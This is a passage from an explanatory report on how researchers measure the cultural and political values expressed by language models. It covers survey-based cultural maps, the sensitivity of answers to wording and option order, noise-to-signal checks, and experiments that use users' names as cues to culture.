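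A Western position on the map is not necessarily an American one. Johnson points out that the United States is closer to the survival end than Australia and the Nordic countries are. Tao and colleagues suggest that the lean may come from English prompts, the training text, or the values of a development team based in the United States. The last explanation would require the team's values to differ from those of most Americans, which is possible, but the study has no data on it.

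### Distance from the United States

*Which Humans?* (Atari, Xue and colleagues, 2023) used much more of the World Values Survey. The cleaned data covered 262 variables and 94,278 people in 65 nations, and the researchers collected 1,000 responses from OpenAI's GPT to each question. Across all the variables, GPT was closest to the United States and Uruguay and furthest from countries such as Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan. The nearest countries differ from those in the map study partly because the map uses ten items that separate societies well, while the full survey also covers subjects such as migration, corruption and security.

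In their main analysis, they correlated GPT's average answers with each nation's averages to see whether GPT rated the same things highly as people there did. They then correlated these scores with an existing measure of cultural distance from the United States, available for 49 of the nations. The result was −0.70, so GPT tended to resemble people less the more their culture differed from that of Americans. Cultural distance accounts for about half of the variation between nations in how well GPT matched them (0.70² = 0.49).

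But GPT's resemblance to a nation correlated even more strongly, at 0.85, with the United Nations' index of human development, and equally strongly with national income per person. GPT's answers may therefore reflect rich, highly developed countries in general more than the United States in particular. Cultural distance, wealth and schooling are correlated, so a few dozen national averages aren't enough to tell which of them explains the resemblance.

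Atari and colleagues also gave GPT two tasks that don't ask for opinions. In one, GPT had to choose the two most closely related items out of three, such as shampoo, hair and beard. Someone who thinks in categories pairs hair with beard, while someone who thinks in relationships pairs hair with shampoo. GPT's choices were closest to those of people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland. In the other task, GPT listed how an average person might complete the sentence "I am…". It gave more personal traits than family and social roles, as people in WEIRD societies tend to do. This supports the suspicion that GPT already treats the "average human being" as a Westerner.

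Even the closest match was not close, and GPT stood apart from every human population on two of the survey's main dimensions of variation. Atari told MacAndrew (2026), in *AI may sound human...but whose values does it reflect?*, that the overall results hardly changed when the team used newer models and translated the questions into Spanish.

### What changed in 2026

These early studies examined models from American and Israeli companies, and the two international studies tested only OpenAI's. In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) repeated the map procedure with twelve models, including the Chinese models Qwen2.5 (in three sizes) and Yi, the French model Mistral, and AceGPT, a Saudi–Chinese model built for Arabic. They could place ten of the models on the map, all in its self-expression half. Qwen2.5-7B (3.38 on the horizontal axis) and Yi-6B (3.28)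 were close to GPT-4o (3.66).

But that half of the map is large. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the newest model in the group, scored only 1.28. It was about 2.4 units from GPT-4o, roughly as far as GPT-4o had been from the average country in the earlier study. Nguyen and Ahmad's noise-to-signal ratio suggests that the exact positions are not very reliable. The general direction agrees with Wightman and colleagues' comparison of more recent commercial models with Europeans, in which Sweden and Bulgaria were at opposite ends of the ranking.

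The two models without a position on the map refused to answer some of the questions. Llama 3.1 declined those on homosexuality and abortion in every wording, and AceGPT declined the one on national pride. A model needs all ten answers to be placed on the map, so the map leaves out the models that are least likely to take a side on contested questions.

Nguyen and Ahmad doubt that training data explains the Western lean, because of where the Chinese models are positioned. They suspect that the lean comes from the instrument, a short set of questions in English. Their results don't rule out the older explanation of training data, since a Chinese developer can train on a great deal of English text, and English questions may draw on that part of the training. AceGPT can't be used to settle the matter either, because it has no valid position.

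Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues (2026) reached what looks like the opposite conclusion in *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements*, which is that models reflect the values of the countries where they were developed. The researchers collected 281 statements from Kialo, a website for structured debates. Four models labelled what agreeing with each statement implied on Hofstede's six dimensions of culture, and human judges checked a sample of the labels. The researchers then asked the same models whether they agreed with each statement. The American models, GPT-4.1 and Llama 3, answered in English, and the Chinese models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 2.5, answered in Chinese. For example, the American models agreed that "Unpaid internships should be banned" and the Chinese models did not, which the researchers interpret as a sign that the Chinese models accept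 hierarchy more.

The comparison behind that conclusion used only statements on which the two national groups had answered differently. Selecting statements this way guarantees a contrast and exaggerates its size, although the contrast could still have run in the wrong direction. The scores for all relevant statements are less tidy. They can range from −2 to 2:

| Dimension (meaning of a high score) | GPT-4.1 | Llama 3 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen 2.5 |
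|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power distance (accepts hierarchy) | −0.10 | −0.52 | −0.43 | −0.04 |
| Individualism | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Achievement (competition, fixed gender roles) | −0.33 | −0.58 | −0.55 | 0.00 |
| Uncertainty avoidance (dislikes risk) | −0.67 | 0.07 | −0.11 | −0.48 |
| Long-term orientation | 0.18 | 1.09 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| Indulgence (enjoyment over restraint) | −0.34 | 0.02 | 0.11 | −0.70 |

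Llama, an American model, was the closest to DeepSeek on five of the six dimensions. GPT and Qwen scored almost the same on acceptance of hierarchy. Negru and colleagues acknowledge that DeepSeek departs from the Chinese pattern. They suggest that it may express a different but equally valid side of Chinese culture, or that its developers had an international audience in mind. With two models per country, the differences could as easily be between companies as between countries.

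The human data are also indirect, because no one had surveyed Chinese or American people on these statements. The researchers instead used Hofstede's published national scores, which come from other questions. They could check whether the models differed in the same direction as the two nations, but not how close any model was to either population. A model might also oppose a ban on unpaid internships for reasons that have little to do with hierarchy, such as the risk that students would have fewer openings.

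Other evidence on Chinese models is mixed. Kan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Representation Bias and Alignment Divergence in Large Language Models*, report that Western models prioritize autonomy, while Chinese models prioritize harmony. But *Faithful or evasive?*, a study of how Chinese and American models translate official documents, cites an evaluation in which models clustered more by how their developers had aligned them than by the developers' nationality.

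The studies are compatible if Chinese models share the general lean towards self-expression but differ from American ones on particular subjects. A model could be closer to Chinese values than GPT is and still be far from the values of Chinese people. To test this, researchers would have to ask both sets of models, and people in both countries, the same questions in both languages. The map studies support a lean towards self-expression when models are asked standard survey questions in English, but they disagree on which country the models are closest to, and none of them isolates the cause.

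### From survey answers to ordinary conversation

People seldom ask a chatbot to rate abortion from 1 to 10 without explaining its answer. Santurkar and colleagues left open whether their results would apply to free-text responses, and Tao and colleagues warned against assuming that survey answers predict a model's everyday behaviour.

In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) tested language models with the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire with 62 propositions and no neutral option. Ten of twelve earlier studies that gave language models this test had forced them to choose an answer. When Röttger and colleagues didn't force a choice, all ten of their models often failed to choose, and several never chose an answer. Most of a sample of these responses presented arguments for both sides. A forced answer from such a model is weak evidence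 of what it would tell a user.

The wording of the prompt also affected the answers. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when asked for its "view". Across ten such wordings, its answers contradicted each other on 23 of the 62 propositions. Röttger and colleagues then asked GPT-3.5 and a Mistral model to write free text, such as a blog post, that took a clear stance. On about a third of the propositions, each model mostly agreed in the multiple-choice format and mostly disagreed in free text. No proposition changed in the other direction, which suggests that the multiple-choice format encouraged agreement.

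Röttger and colleagues concluded that researchers should make local claims about how a model behaves in a given kind of task, not global claims about its values. All the models dated from 2023, and they thought it plausible that later training would make answers more stable. But more stable answers in one format would not show that a model gives the same answers in another.

Defenders of questionnaires reply that the general direction is stable even if single answers aren't. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that fixed options make large comparisons practical, and cites earlier work in which models leaned the same way on many different political tests. The experiment by Röttger and colleagues partly supports this view, since both models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the compass under all ten wordings. Agreement among questionnaires is weaker evidence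 of how models respond in conversation, because it may only show that they respond to all questionnaires alike.

Realistic tasks provide better support for a general lean. In *IssueBench* (2025), Röttger, Hinck and colleagues combined 3,916 kinds of writing request from real conversations, such as "write a blog about", with 212 political issues. They ran a large sample of these prompts on eight models and classified the stance of each text. Each model took a single stance in at least half of its texts on more than 70 per cent of the issues. GPT-4o-mini did so on 180 of the 212 issues, and on 111 of those its usual stance was for or against rather than neutral. The three Qwen models took stances much like those of the American models. On 20 issues with American polling data, all eight models were closer to Democratic voters than to Republican ones.

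So the lean is not merely a product of the multiple-choice format, but a questionnaire may still not reveal which values a given model will express in conversation. In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) tested this by giving eight open models two versions of a standard questionnaire on ten values, such as security, power and hedonism. They also took 104 real queries from chatbot conversations and advice columns or forums, each with five possible replies. An earlier study had linked many of these replies to particular values by asking people how closely each one matched their own thinking. Song and colleagues measured how probable each reply was for each model and used those probabilities to rank the ten values.

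The two questionnaires gave similar rankings of a model's values, with an average rank correlation of 0.74 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). The correlation between the questionnaires and the replies was only about 0.3. In all eight models, power ranked higher in the replies than in the longer questionnaire, and hedonism ranked lower. People's questionnaire answers helped predict which replies they identified with, so the two methods seem to measure things that are at least partly related.

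Song and colleagues think models detect what a questionnaire item is about and give the socially approved answer. When the researchers reworded the items to obscure their subject, the models' answers became less consistent. The method has its own limits because it scores replies that someone else wrote, not what the model would have written. The match also varied between models, from a correlation of 0.72 to slightly below zero.

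Test scores can give false reassurance. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) gives the example of a company that releases a model because it scores low on a test of sexism, although the model remains biased in use. The paper recommends tests that resemble the tasks people give to models. According to the review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), open-ended answers fit the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of human values better than questionnaire answers do, but still imperfectly. A model's values may not be organised like a person's, whichever method researchers use.

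An evaluator who wants to know what a model would tell someone with an ageing parent should therefore ask it for advice, in many wordings, and score the replies. Jeripity Venkata's audit did roughly this, although with few replies per condition, and found that the default English advice was strongly individualist. This fits the lean on the cultural map, but the audit is much better evidence about the advice than the map is.

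## Checking that the measured position is more than noise

Tao and colleagues placed GPT-4o 0.20 units from Finland on the cultural map. That distance is informative only if the model's position stays roughly the same when an evaluator changes details unrelated to culture, such as the order of the answer options. If reversing the options moved the model next to Japan, its closeness to Finland would reflect the questionnaire's format more than the model's values.

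The order of the answer options can change a model's answers a great deal. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) found that reversing the options shifted models' average answer by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, towards the options that came last. *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses* (Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier, 2025) reports a similar preference for late options on questions from the World Values Survey. Option order also affects people's answers, but usually much less.

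### Three assumptions behind the survey method

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested three assumptions that evaluators often make without checking:

- Stability: a model's cultural alignment stays much the same when the format of the test changes but its meaning does not.
- Extrapolability: agreement with a culture on a few issues predicts agreement on others.
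- Steerability: a prompt can reliably make a model answer from the viewpoint of a particular culture.

They used five leading models of the time, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Mistral. To test stability, they took 180 survey questions that people in 15 countries had answered on four-point scales. They listed the options in ascending or descending order and asked the models for either an option's number or its full text. For "How important is religion in your life?", option 1 was "Very important" in one version and "Not at all important" in the other.

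Every model's answers changed significantly with the format. To judge the size of these changes, Khan and colleagues rescaled all answers to run from 0 to 1 and calculated the standard deviation across countries, which was 0.114. The effects of format were often larger than that.

The researchers also tested stability without asking about values directly. GPT-4o rewrote cover letters into pairs with opposite tones, such as individualist and collectivist, producing 100 pairs for each of Hofstede's six dimensions. The five models then rated the letters while the researchers varied four things: whether the model compared two letters or rated each alone, how many points the scale had, whether the model gave reasons first, and whether it played a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach. Across the four changes and six dimensions, 13 of the 24 combinations showed an effect significant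 at the 1 per cent level.

This is weaker evidence of noise than the result from reversing the options. An applicant and a hiring manager could reasonably prefer different letters, and a model that reasons first may reach a more considered judgment.

To test extrapolability, Khan and colleagues had the models answer Hofstede's 24-question survey as people from 65 countries, with each model covering 13. They grouped the countries by their scores on all six dimensions, then regrouped them using only some of them. They compared the groupings with an index that is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for chance. The match was close to chance with one or two dimensions and rose above 0.8 only with most of the six. Some of that rise is automatic, because five of the six dimensions contain most of the information in the full set.

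The human data showed the same pattern, so the failure is not unique to language models. Knowing that a country is individualist doesn't help much in predicting whether its people plan for the long term. An evaluator who finds that a model matches Koreans on hierarchy therefore has little reason to expect a match on family duty.

To test steerability, they reused the 180 questions and told each model to imagine being a person from one of the 15 countries. On average, the models' answers were 6.14 times as far from the human answers as the countries' answers were from each other. They then used a program to improve the prompt, training it on half of the questions and their human answers. This lowered the ratio to 1.94, so another country's answers were still, on average, a better guide to a population than the model's.

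The comparison puts the models at a disadvantage, however, because the human figures are averages over whole populations, and averages tend to lie towards the middle of a scale. An individual Brazilian who ticked one option per question would probably also be further from Brazil's averages than Britain's averages are. The drop from 6.14 to 1.94 also shows that a model that does poorly with one prompt may do better with another.

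### How a selective test can mislead

Khan and colleagues ended with a case study of a result by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, who had made GPT-4o choose between saving lives in different countries. Mazeika's team concluded that the model valued lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and both well above lives in the United States, and suggested that such preferences were deeply ingrained.

Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o about every pair of the same 11 countries, in both orders, on two scales. The four-point scale ran from strongly preferring one option to strongly preferring the other, with no midpoint, and GPT-4o's answers again ranked the countries. The five-point scale added "No preference", which GPT-4o chose every time, so all 11 countries scored exactly 0.50.

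Either result could mislead readers if published alone, the first by suggesting that the model ranks nationalities and the second by suggesting that it has no such leanings. The neutral answers don't prove that the forced ones are meaningless, since a leaning that appears only when the model must choose could still matter in a system that requires a choice. But they show that the ranking depends on a format that excludes the neutral answer, which GPT-4o gives whenever it can. The two studies also calculated their rankings differently, so this was not an exact replication.

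Khan and colleagues object to drawing broad conclusions from one narrow test. They don't conclude that surveys of models are worthless, and they accept that the three assumptions may hold in particular cases.

### Measuring noise against differences between models

Nguyen and Ahmad offer a way to decide, question by question, whether an answer is steady enough to interpret. For each of their 12 models and the map's ten questions, they ran one prompt 10 times to measure random variation, and used 30 versions of the prompt to measure sensitivity to wording. The versions combined ten descriptions of the respondent, like those that Tao and colleagues used, with a neutral, friendly or combative tone. They then calculated

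noise-to-signal ratio = (variation across runs + variation across wordings) / variation between models

Each term is a standard deviation. Suppose a model's answers to a question vary by 0.4 across runs and 0.8 across wordings, while the models' average answers differ by 1.0. The ratio is (0.4 + 0.8) / 1.0 = 1.2. A ratio above 1 fails the check, because the noise in one model's answers is then larger than the typical difference between models.

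Three of the 120 pairs of model and question had no ratio because the model refused to answer. Of the other 117 ratios, 49 (42 per cent) exceeded 1, and 14 of those exceeded 2. Newer or larger models were not always steadier. GPT-4o failed on six of the ten questions, compared with two for the smaller GPT-4o-mini.

Tone alone moved Mistral-7B by 2.41 units on the map, about the distance between GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Qwen2.5-3B moved by only 0.11.

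The cut-off is debatable because adding the two kinds of variation assumes the worst case. If they are independent, the usual method is to take the square root of the sum of their squares. This gives 0.89 in the invented example, which would then pass. Applying this method to the figures that Nguyen and Ahmad published would turn about a dozen of the 49 failures into passes, but nearly a third of the 117 pairs would still fail.

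In other respects the ratio probably understates the noise, because the 30 versions changed only the introduction, not the question or its options. Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) found in *The Unsampled Truth* that, in most of 13 small models, changing the task instruction or the symbols that label the options moved answers to personality questions more than rewording the question did.

The measured position also depends on how the model generates its answers. Libovický compared a small Mistral model with Americans on the World Values Survey, letting it reason before each answer. When the model picked words at random in proportion to their probability, as chatbots usually do, the mean squared difference was 0.022, similar to the differences between Western countries. When it always picked the most probable word, the difference was 0.188, more than twice that between Germany and Iran.

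### The trouble with the denominator

The bottom half of the ratio is the spread between the models in the study, so a model's result depends on which other models the researchers included. Four cases from Nguyen and Ahmad show how this works:

| Model | Question | Across runs | Across wordings | Between models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Is homosexuality justifiable? | 0.00 | 1.23 | 2.16 | 0.57 |
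| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qualities to teach children | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 2.55 |
| AceGPT-7B | Is abortion justifiable? | 4.12 | 3.97 | 1.46 | 5.56 |
| AceGPT-7B | Is more respect for authority good? | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.59 | 0.00 |

Claude passes on homosexuality, although 25 of 29 rewordings changed its answer. It passes because the 12 models disagreed widely on this question. Had the researchers tested only models with similar views, and found a spread of 1.0, the same answers from Claude would have scored 1.23 and failed. Adding one eccentric model to a study has the opposite effect and makes all the others look steadier. (Claude's zero across runs is also a minimum, since Anthropic's interface offers no control over random variation.)

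Nguyen and Ahmad call the denominator "cultural signal", but it measures differences between models, not between cultures. If all 12 models consistently gave the typical Finnish answer, the denominator would be close to zero and even slight noise would be enough to fail the test, although the models would clearly resemble Finns. To learn whether a model is closer to Finland than to Jordan, an evaluator should compare the noise with the differences between countries, as Khan and colleagues did.

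Differences between models may not reflect values either. In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) gave 56 models personality and risk questionnaires that include opposite statements, such as "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool". People who agree with one kind of statement usually disagree with the other. For neuroticism, the correlation between agreement with the two kinds was −0.82 among people but +0.68 among models, so models that agreed more with one kind also tended to agree more with its opposite.

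Across five personality traits, Meyer and colleagues attribute 81 to 90 per cent of the systematic variation between models to this tendency to favour one end of the scale, compared with 9 to 16 per cent among people. The tendency was weaker in commercial models but still present. The study did not test cultural values. If the tendency also affects answers about those, it would widen the spread between models and lower the noise-to-signal ratio, so a test that mostly measured a preference for high numbers could look reliable.

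### When a model won't answer

The AceGPT result on authority is misleading for another reason. Its ratio of 0.00, which suggests perfect steadiness, covers only usable answers, and the model gave a usable answer in only 3 of 10 runs and to 15 of 30 wordings.

Nguyen and Ahmad avoid the worst version of this mistake by treating a complete refusal as missing data, not as zero variation. The answers are not missing at random, because the questions that models refuse are among those that best separate countries on the map. Dropping these questions would make models look more alike than they are, while filling in an answer means inventing one. As an illustration, they filled in AceGPT's missing answer on national pride, which placed the model nearest to countries in East Asia and Eastern Europe, with no Middle Eastern country nearby. They don't treat this as a real position.

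Rewording a question to avoid refusals can make it less reliable. AceGPT often refused the survey's question about how important God is, so an earlier version of the test asked about "the role of God" instead. The reworded question was the least reliable of the ten, with a median ratio of 1.45. Restoring the original wording lowered the median to 0.95, but AceGPT's refusals returned.

### Why a general lean can survive

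The ten models that Nguyen and Ahmad placed on the map all leaned towards self-expression, but their horizontal positions ranged from 0.88 to 6.05. Their vertical positions ranged from −1.72, on the traditional side, to 3.96, far into the secular side, so the models shared a direction only on the horizontal axis. That direction is easier to establish than a model's position, because a model at 3.4 on the horizontal axis can move two units in any direction and stay on the self-expression side, but a move of half a unit can change which country is nearest.

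Averaging also reduces the noise. If ten models' positions each have an independent error of about 2 units, the error in their average is about 0.6 (2/√10). The ten models averaged 2.97 on the horizontal axis, far from the middle compared with that error. The friendly and combative tones also tended to push models further towards self-expression and away from the middle.

Single answers show a similar pattern. *The Generation Gap* (2024) reports that eight prompts produced inconsistent answers to 56.3 per cent of World Values Survey questions. For 95.5 per cent of the questions, though, more than half of the answers fell on the most common option or one next to it. This preserves a general direction, but one step on a four-point scale is a third of the scale's length. That is about three times the standard deviation that Khan and colleagues measured between countries, so a one-step difference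 can easily change which country is closest to the model.

Rankings of models behave in much the same way, and in one study they were dependable at the top and bottom but not in the middle. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 224 scenarios, each with two defensible courses of action that reflected opposite values. The models made secular or emancipative choices 57 per cent of the time when acting as an agent for someone and 80 per cent of the time when judging another person's behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5 nevertheless ranked first or second in every role, while a Russian model, T-Lite, moved between 4th and 19th on one axis.

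A lean can persist through these changes without reflecting values, because it may come from a flaw shared by every version of the test. Didenko and colleagues kept the options in a fixed order, and the secular or emancipative option came second in 129 of the 141 scenarios where they could identify it automatically. A model that simply tended to pick the second option would have ranked high in every role.

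The cultural map has a similar weakness. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini rated homosexuality 10 out of 10, "always justifiable", under every wording. This could reflect a firm view or a habit of choosing the top of the scale, and repeating the question with the same scale won't show which.

### Checks to run and report

Before collecting any answers, an evaluator should write down the questions, prompts, reference population and measure, as Khan and colleagues recommend, so that nobody can pick the most striking result afterwards. They also suggest asking others to try to overturn the finding. The test itself should include the following checks:

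- Reverse the order of the options in half of the runs, and report both results as well as the average. Didenko and colleagues cite evidence that, for the same money, this improves reliability more than repeating one order does.
- Reverse the meaning of some questions, for instance by asking how *unjustifiable* something is. A model with a view should move to the other end of the scale.
- Offer a neutral option in one version and leave it out in another.
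- Keep the survey's own wording as the main version, and try several introductions in at least two tones.
- Collect about 100 answers per question with the settings that users get. Libovický found that average differences settle at around that number, while measures that compare whole distributions need several hundred. Most earlier studies used between one and ten.
- Give a range for the model's position, not just a point. If the range covers eight countries, name all eight.
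- Publish the noise-to-signal ratio for each question along with the list of models behind it, and recalculate it with each model left out in turn. Report the noise relative to differences between countries as well.
- Count refusals for each question and wording, separately from blank or unreadable replies. Of the 2,658 unusable English answers that Didenko and colleagues recorded, only 51 were explicit refusals.

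Finally, the evaluator should compare the results with the model's free-text advice on the same issues. Kabir, Abrar and Ananiadou found in *Break the Checkbox* that models matched human survey data more closely when the researchers didn't force an answer, so a multiple-choice test can understate cultural alignment as well as exaggerate a lean. Someone has to decide what position each free-text reply takes, so two people should classify a sample independently and report how often they agree. They should have a category for replies that take no side.

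## Using names as cues to culture

The checks so far apply to a model's default values. To find out whether Min-ji would get different advice from Emily, an evaluator has to add a cue to the prompt, and the simplest is a name. The evaluator sends the same question many times under each name and compares the replies. If the replies differ between names by more than they normally vary under one name, the name is the reason, because nothing else in the prompt changed.

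### From job applications to chatbots

Social scientists developed this method to detect discrimination by people. The economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements with about 5,000 invented CVs under typically white or typically Black American names. Sakunkoo and Sakunkoo (2025), in *Name of Thrones*, report that the CVs with white names received 50 per cent more calls back. They also describe a study by Roland Fryer and Steven Levitt, in which names correlated with how people's lives turned out, but the correlation disappeared when the researchers controlled for background. The two results are compatible because an employer may react to a name even if it adds nothing to what the applicant's background already predicts.

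People give chatbots their names when they paste in their CVs or ask for an email that ends with their name. Some chatbots store the name in a memory feature and reuse it in later conversations, so it could affect a reply months after the user last typed it. *Presumed Cultural Identity* (Pawar, Arora and colleagues, 2025) cites an OpenAI analysis in which the user's name was the most common item in ChatGPT's memory.

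OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024) describes a study of such effects across millions of real requests. To protect users' privacy, GPT-4o analysed the conversations for patterns. The quality of the replies didn't depend on the gender or ethnicity that a name suggested. GPT-4o rated the differences between replies as harmful stereotypes in about 0.1 per cent of cases overall, and in up to about 1 per cent in some areas for older models. Its ratings matched those of human raters more than 90 per cent of the time on gender, but less often on race and ethnicity. The study mostly covered English conversations, common American names and four broad racial or ethnic groups. OpenAI was still using a version of the test in 2026, on GPT-5.6, but compared only male and female names.

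A model may respond differently to different names even if it rarely produces harmful stereotypes. If ChatGPT regularly gave more weight to family duty when the user was called Min-ji, a rater might class the difference as harmless tailoring. OpenAI found differences of this kind in stories, which more often had female protagonists when the user had a female-sounding name.

### An experiment with 900 names

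Pawar and colleagues looked for any presumption about a user's culture, harmful or not. They took 900 first names from a dataset of Facebook users' names, 30 of the most popular in each of 30 countries, half male and half female. They treated each country as one culture and included only countries with at least 200 usable entries in CANDLE, a database of statements about cultures, for example that laksa is a Singaporean soup.

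They then prepared more than 80 questions about food and drink, traditions, and clothing. They wrote some by hand. For the rest, they had a model turn groups of CANDLE entries into general questions and kept the most useful ones. None named a country. Typical examples are "What are some dinner options I can try?" and "What color should I wear to a wedding?" Each prompt began with "My name is" and one of the names. Four open models answered the questions, and GPT-4o-mini answered them for half as many names. All five are now old.

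A larger Llama model labelled whether each reply favoured each of the 30 countries, with particular weight on the first suggestion. A reply with suggestions from several countries didn't count as a presumption. Two doctoral students independently labelled 300 replies and settled their disagreements, and the model's labels matched theirs 91 per cent of the time.

Models favour some countries, including the United States, Türkiye, China and Italy, even when they have no name to go on. Pawar and colleagues therefore subtracted the rate without a name:

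name effect = share of replies favouring a country, for names from that country − share favouring it with no name

Suppose 25 of 100 replies favour Korea when the user has a Korean name, and 2 of 100 do when no name is given. The name effect is then 0.25 − 0.02 = 0.23.

The share of replies about clothing that favoured the name's country rose from 0.1% without a name to 5% with one. For traditions, it rose from 6.1% to 9.8%. The first increase is fiftyfold and the second about 1.6-fold, but they are similar in percentage points (4.9 and 3.7). Even with a name, the judge detected no presumption in about nine in ten replies.

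Both increases are smaller than the judge's 9 per cent error rate. Subtraction removes errors that the judge makes equally often with and without a name, but other errors may remain. Many replies greet the user by name, and a greeting such as "Hello Hiroyuki" may make the judge more likely to classify the suggestions as Japanese.

The averages also hide large differences between countries. The effect was strongest for names from Japan, South Korea, India and the United States, where it reached 0.2 to 0.35, so Min-ji's name is among those most likely to make a model presume a background. Names from Ireland, Brazil and the Philippines drew more generic or varied replies. For Canada, Sweden and Switzerland, the effect was negative in some models, so a popular Canadian name made Canadian suggestions slightly rarer than no name did. Pawar and colleagues suggest that countries with high internet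 use may be better represented in both the list of names and the models' training data.

The experiment provides much less evidence about values. Only one question was directly about them (which values to instil in one's children), and the others were about topics such as desserts, winter clothes and good-luck charms. Questions containing the word "tradition" also produced far more presumptions than others, which is understandable, because a model can't recommend a traditional wedding outfit without choosing a tradition or listing several. The results show that models infer a background from a name and act on it, but they are weak evidence that a name changes advice about ageing parents.

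### Maria, Ali and Jun

Many of the names were popular in more than one country. For these, Pawar and colleagues compared how often the replies favoured each of the countries where the name was on the list:

| Name | Share of replies favouring each country |
|---|---|
| Maria | Mexico 11.5%, United States 9.1%, Italy 9.0%, Spain 4.7%, Brazil 3.0%, Peru 2.0%, Portugal 0.8% |
| Ali | Türkiye 7.3%, Iran 4.7%, Morocco 3.5%, Egypt 2.2% |
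| Jun | Japan 19.5%, China 10.1%, Philippines 2.8% |

A Portuguese Maria was therefore about fourteen times as likely to get Mexican suggestions as Portuguese ones. Cultural presumptions appeared in 4 per cent of replies for shared names, compared with 7 per cent for other names. The presumptions for shared names tended to favour the same few countries.

Pawar and colleagues also asked the models directly where people with these names came from, first allowing several countries and then only one. For 92.5 per cent of the Canadian names, the models listed Canada as a possibility but chose another country, often the United States, when they could give only one. The United States is a reasonable guess because, if Emily is equally popular in both countries, there are about eight American Emilys for every Canadian one. However, a chatbot that always guessed the more likely country would be wrong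 about every Canadian Emily.

### Why a distinctive name can still mislead

An evaluator might try to avoid this problem by choosing names that are much more common in one group than in any other. That doesn't always work, as some invented figures show:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 10 million | 300 million |
| Share with the name | 1% | 0.05% |
| People with the name | 100,000 | 150,000 |

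Most people would call a name typical of group A if it were twenty times as common there as in group B. But if group B is thirty times as large as group A, 60 per cent of the people with that name belong to group B. The name would have to be more than thirty times as common in group A for most of the people who have it to belong to group A, and 270 times as common for nine in ten to belong to it.

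For a chatbot, the relevant number is how many people with the name use the service. If half of group A uses it but only a tenth of group B does, 50,000 users with the name are from group A and 15,000 are from group B, so the same guess would be right 77 per cent of the time. Few evaluators have figures like these, and the percentage may differ between chatbots or from year to year.

### What a list of names leaves out

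*Prompt and Prejudice* (Berlincioni, Cultrera and colleagues, 2024) tests models' moral judgments using more than 300 of the most frequent names in government records, sorted into seven groups such as Anglo, Arab and Asian. It adds a name to each statement, changing "I robbed the woman", for instance, to "Sam says: I robbed the woman". Common names represent many people, but results for a group as broad as "Asian" can't show whether a model treats Korean and Indian names alike.

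Using only common names also leaves out most of the variety in naming. Gautam, Subramonian and colleagues (2024), in *Stop! In the Name of Flaws*, cite a study of a century of first names in Israel's population registry. Names with more than 100 bearers covered 91 per cent of the people but less than 3 per cent of the names. An evaluator who used only those names would represent most Israelis but would not learn how a model responds to unusual names.

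Other researchers choose distinctive names. For a 2026 study, Sakunkoo and Sakunkoo collected names from population databases and the rosters of international academic and music competitions, had native speakers check them, and dropped any that were ambiguous. They acknowledge that competitors often come from better-off families and expect this bias to be about the same for every group, but they had no data on the families to confirm it.

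Dropping ambiguous names gives a cleaner cue, but it changes whom the test represents. Suppose half of a group has distinctive names, and a model presumes the group's culture in 20 per cent of replies to them and 2 per cent of replies to the other half. A test with only distinctive names would report 20 per cent, although the average for the group is 11 per cent. Gautam and colleagues call this selection bias. The usual alternative is to assign each ambiguous name to its most likely group, which misclassifies the same kinds of people every time.

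People with distinctive names may also differ from the rest of their group. Immigrant parents often have to weigh a name from their own culture against one that will attract less prejudice, so a Korean American called Min-ji and another called Emily may come from families with different migration histories. Names go in and out of fashion, so they can suggest a person's age. Gautam and colleagues note that many Germans associate the name Kevin with a lower social class, and that South Indian names often indicate caste. If a model gives Min-ji and Emily different advice, it may be responding to any of these associations.

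The effect of a first name can also depend on the surname. In *Name of Thrones*, Sakunkoo and Sakunkoo asked GPT-4o-mini to predict students' school maths scores from only a first name and a surname. Giving a girl with a Thai surname a typically white first name raised her predicted score from about 82.5 to 84.3. The same change lowered the predicted score of a boy with a Chinese surname from 86.1 to 84.0. A test with first names alone, such as the one by Pawar and colleagues, can't detect this kind of interaction. To detect it for Min-ji, an evaluator would need to try at least Kim Min-ji, Emily Kim and Emily Clark.

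### Objections to using names, and a defence

Gautam and colleagues object to using names to classify people at all. They argue first that researchers can't know how often they misclassify people by name unless they ask those people how they identify. Even then, an error rate from one population doesn't carry over to another. They cite an evaluation that compared the results of name-based classification tools with the stated identities of nearly 20,000 social science authors, most of them in the United States. The tools misclassified fewer than 10 per cent of people who identified as white, Chinese or Korean, but 55 to 75 per cent of those who identified as Filipino, Black, or Middle Eastern and North African.

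These differences also affect tests of models. Many Filipinos have Spanish or English names, so a list of popular Filipino names is a weaker cue to culture than a list of Korean ones. Pawar and colleagues found that models gave generic replies for Filipino names, perhaps more because the names are ambiguous than because the models avoid assumptions about culture.

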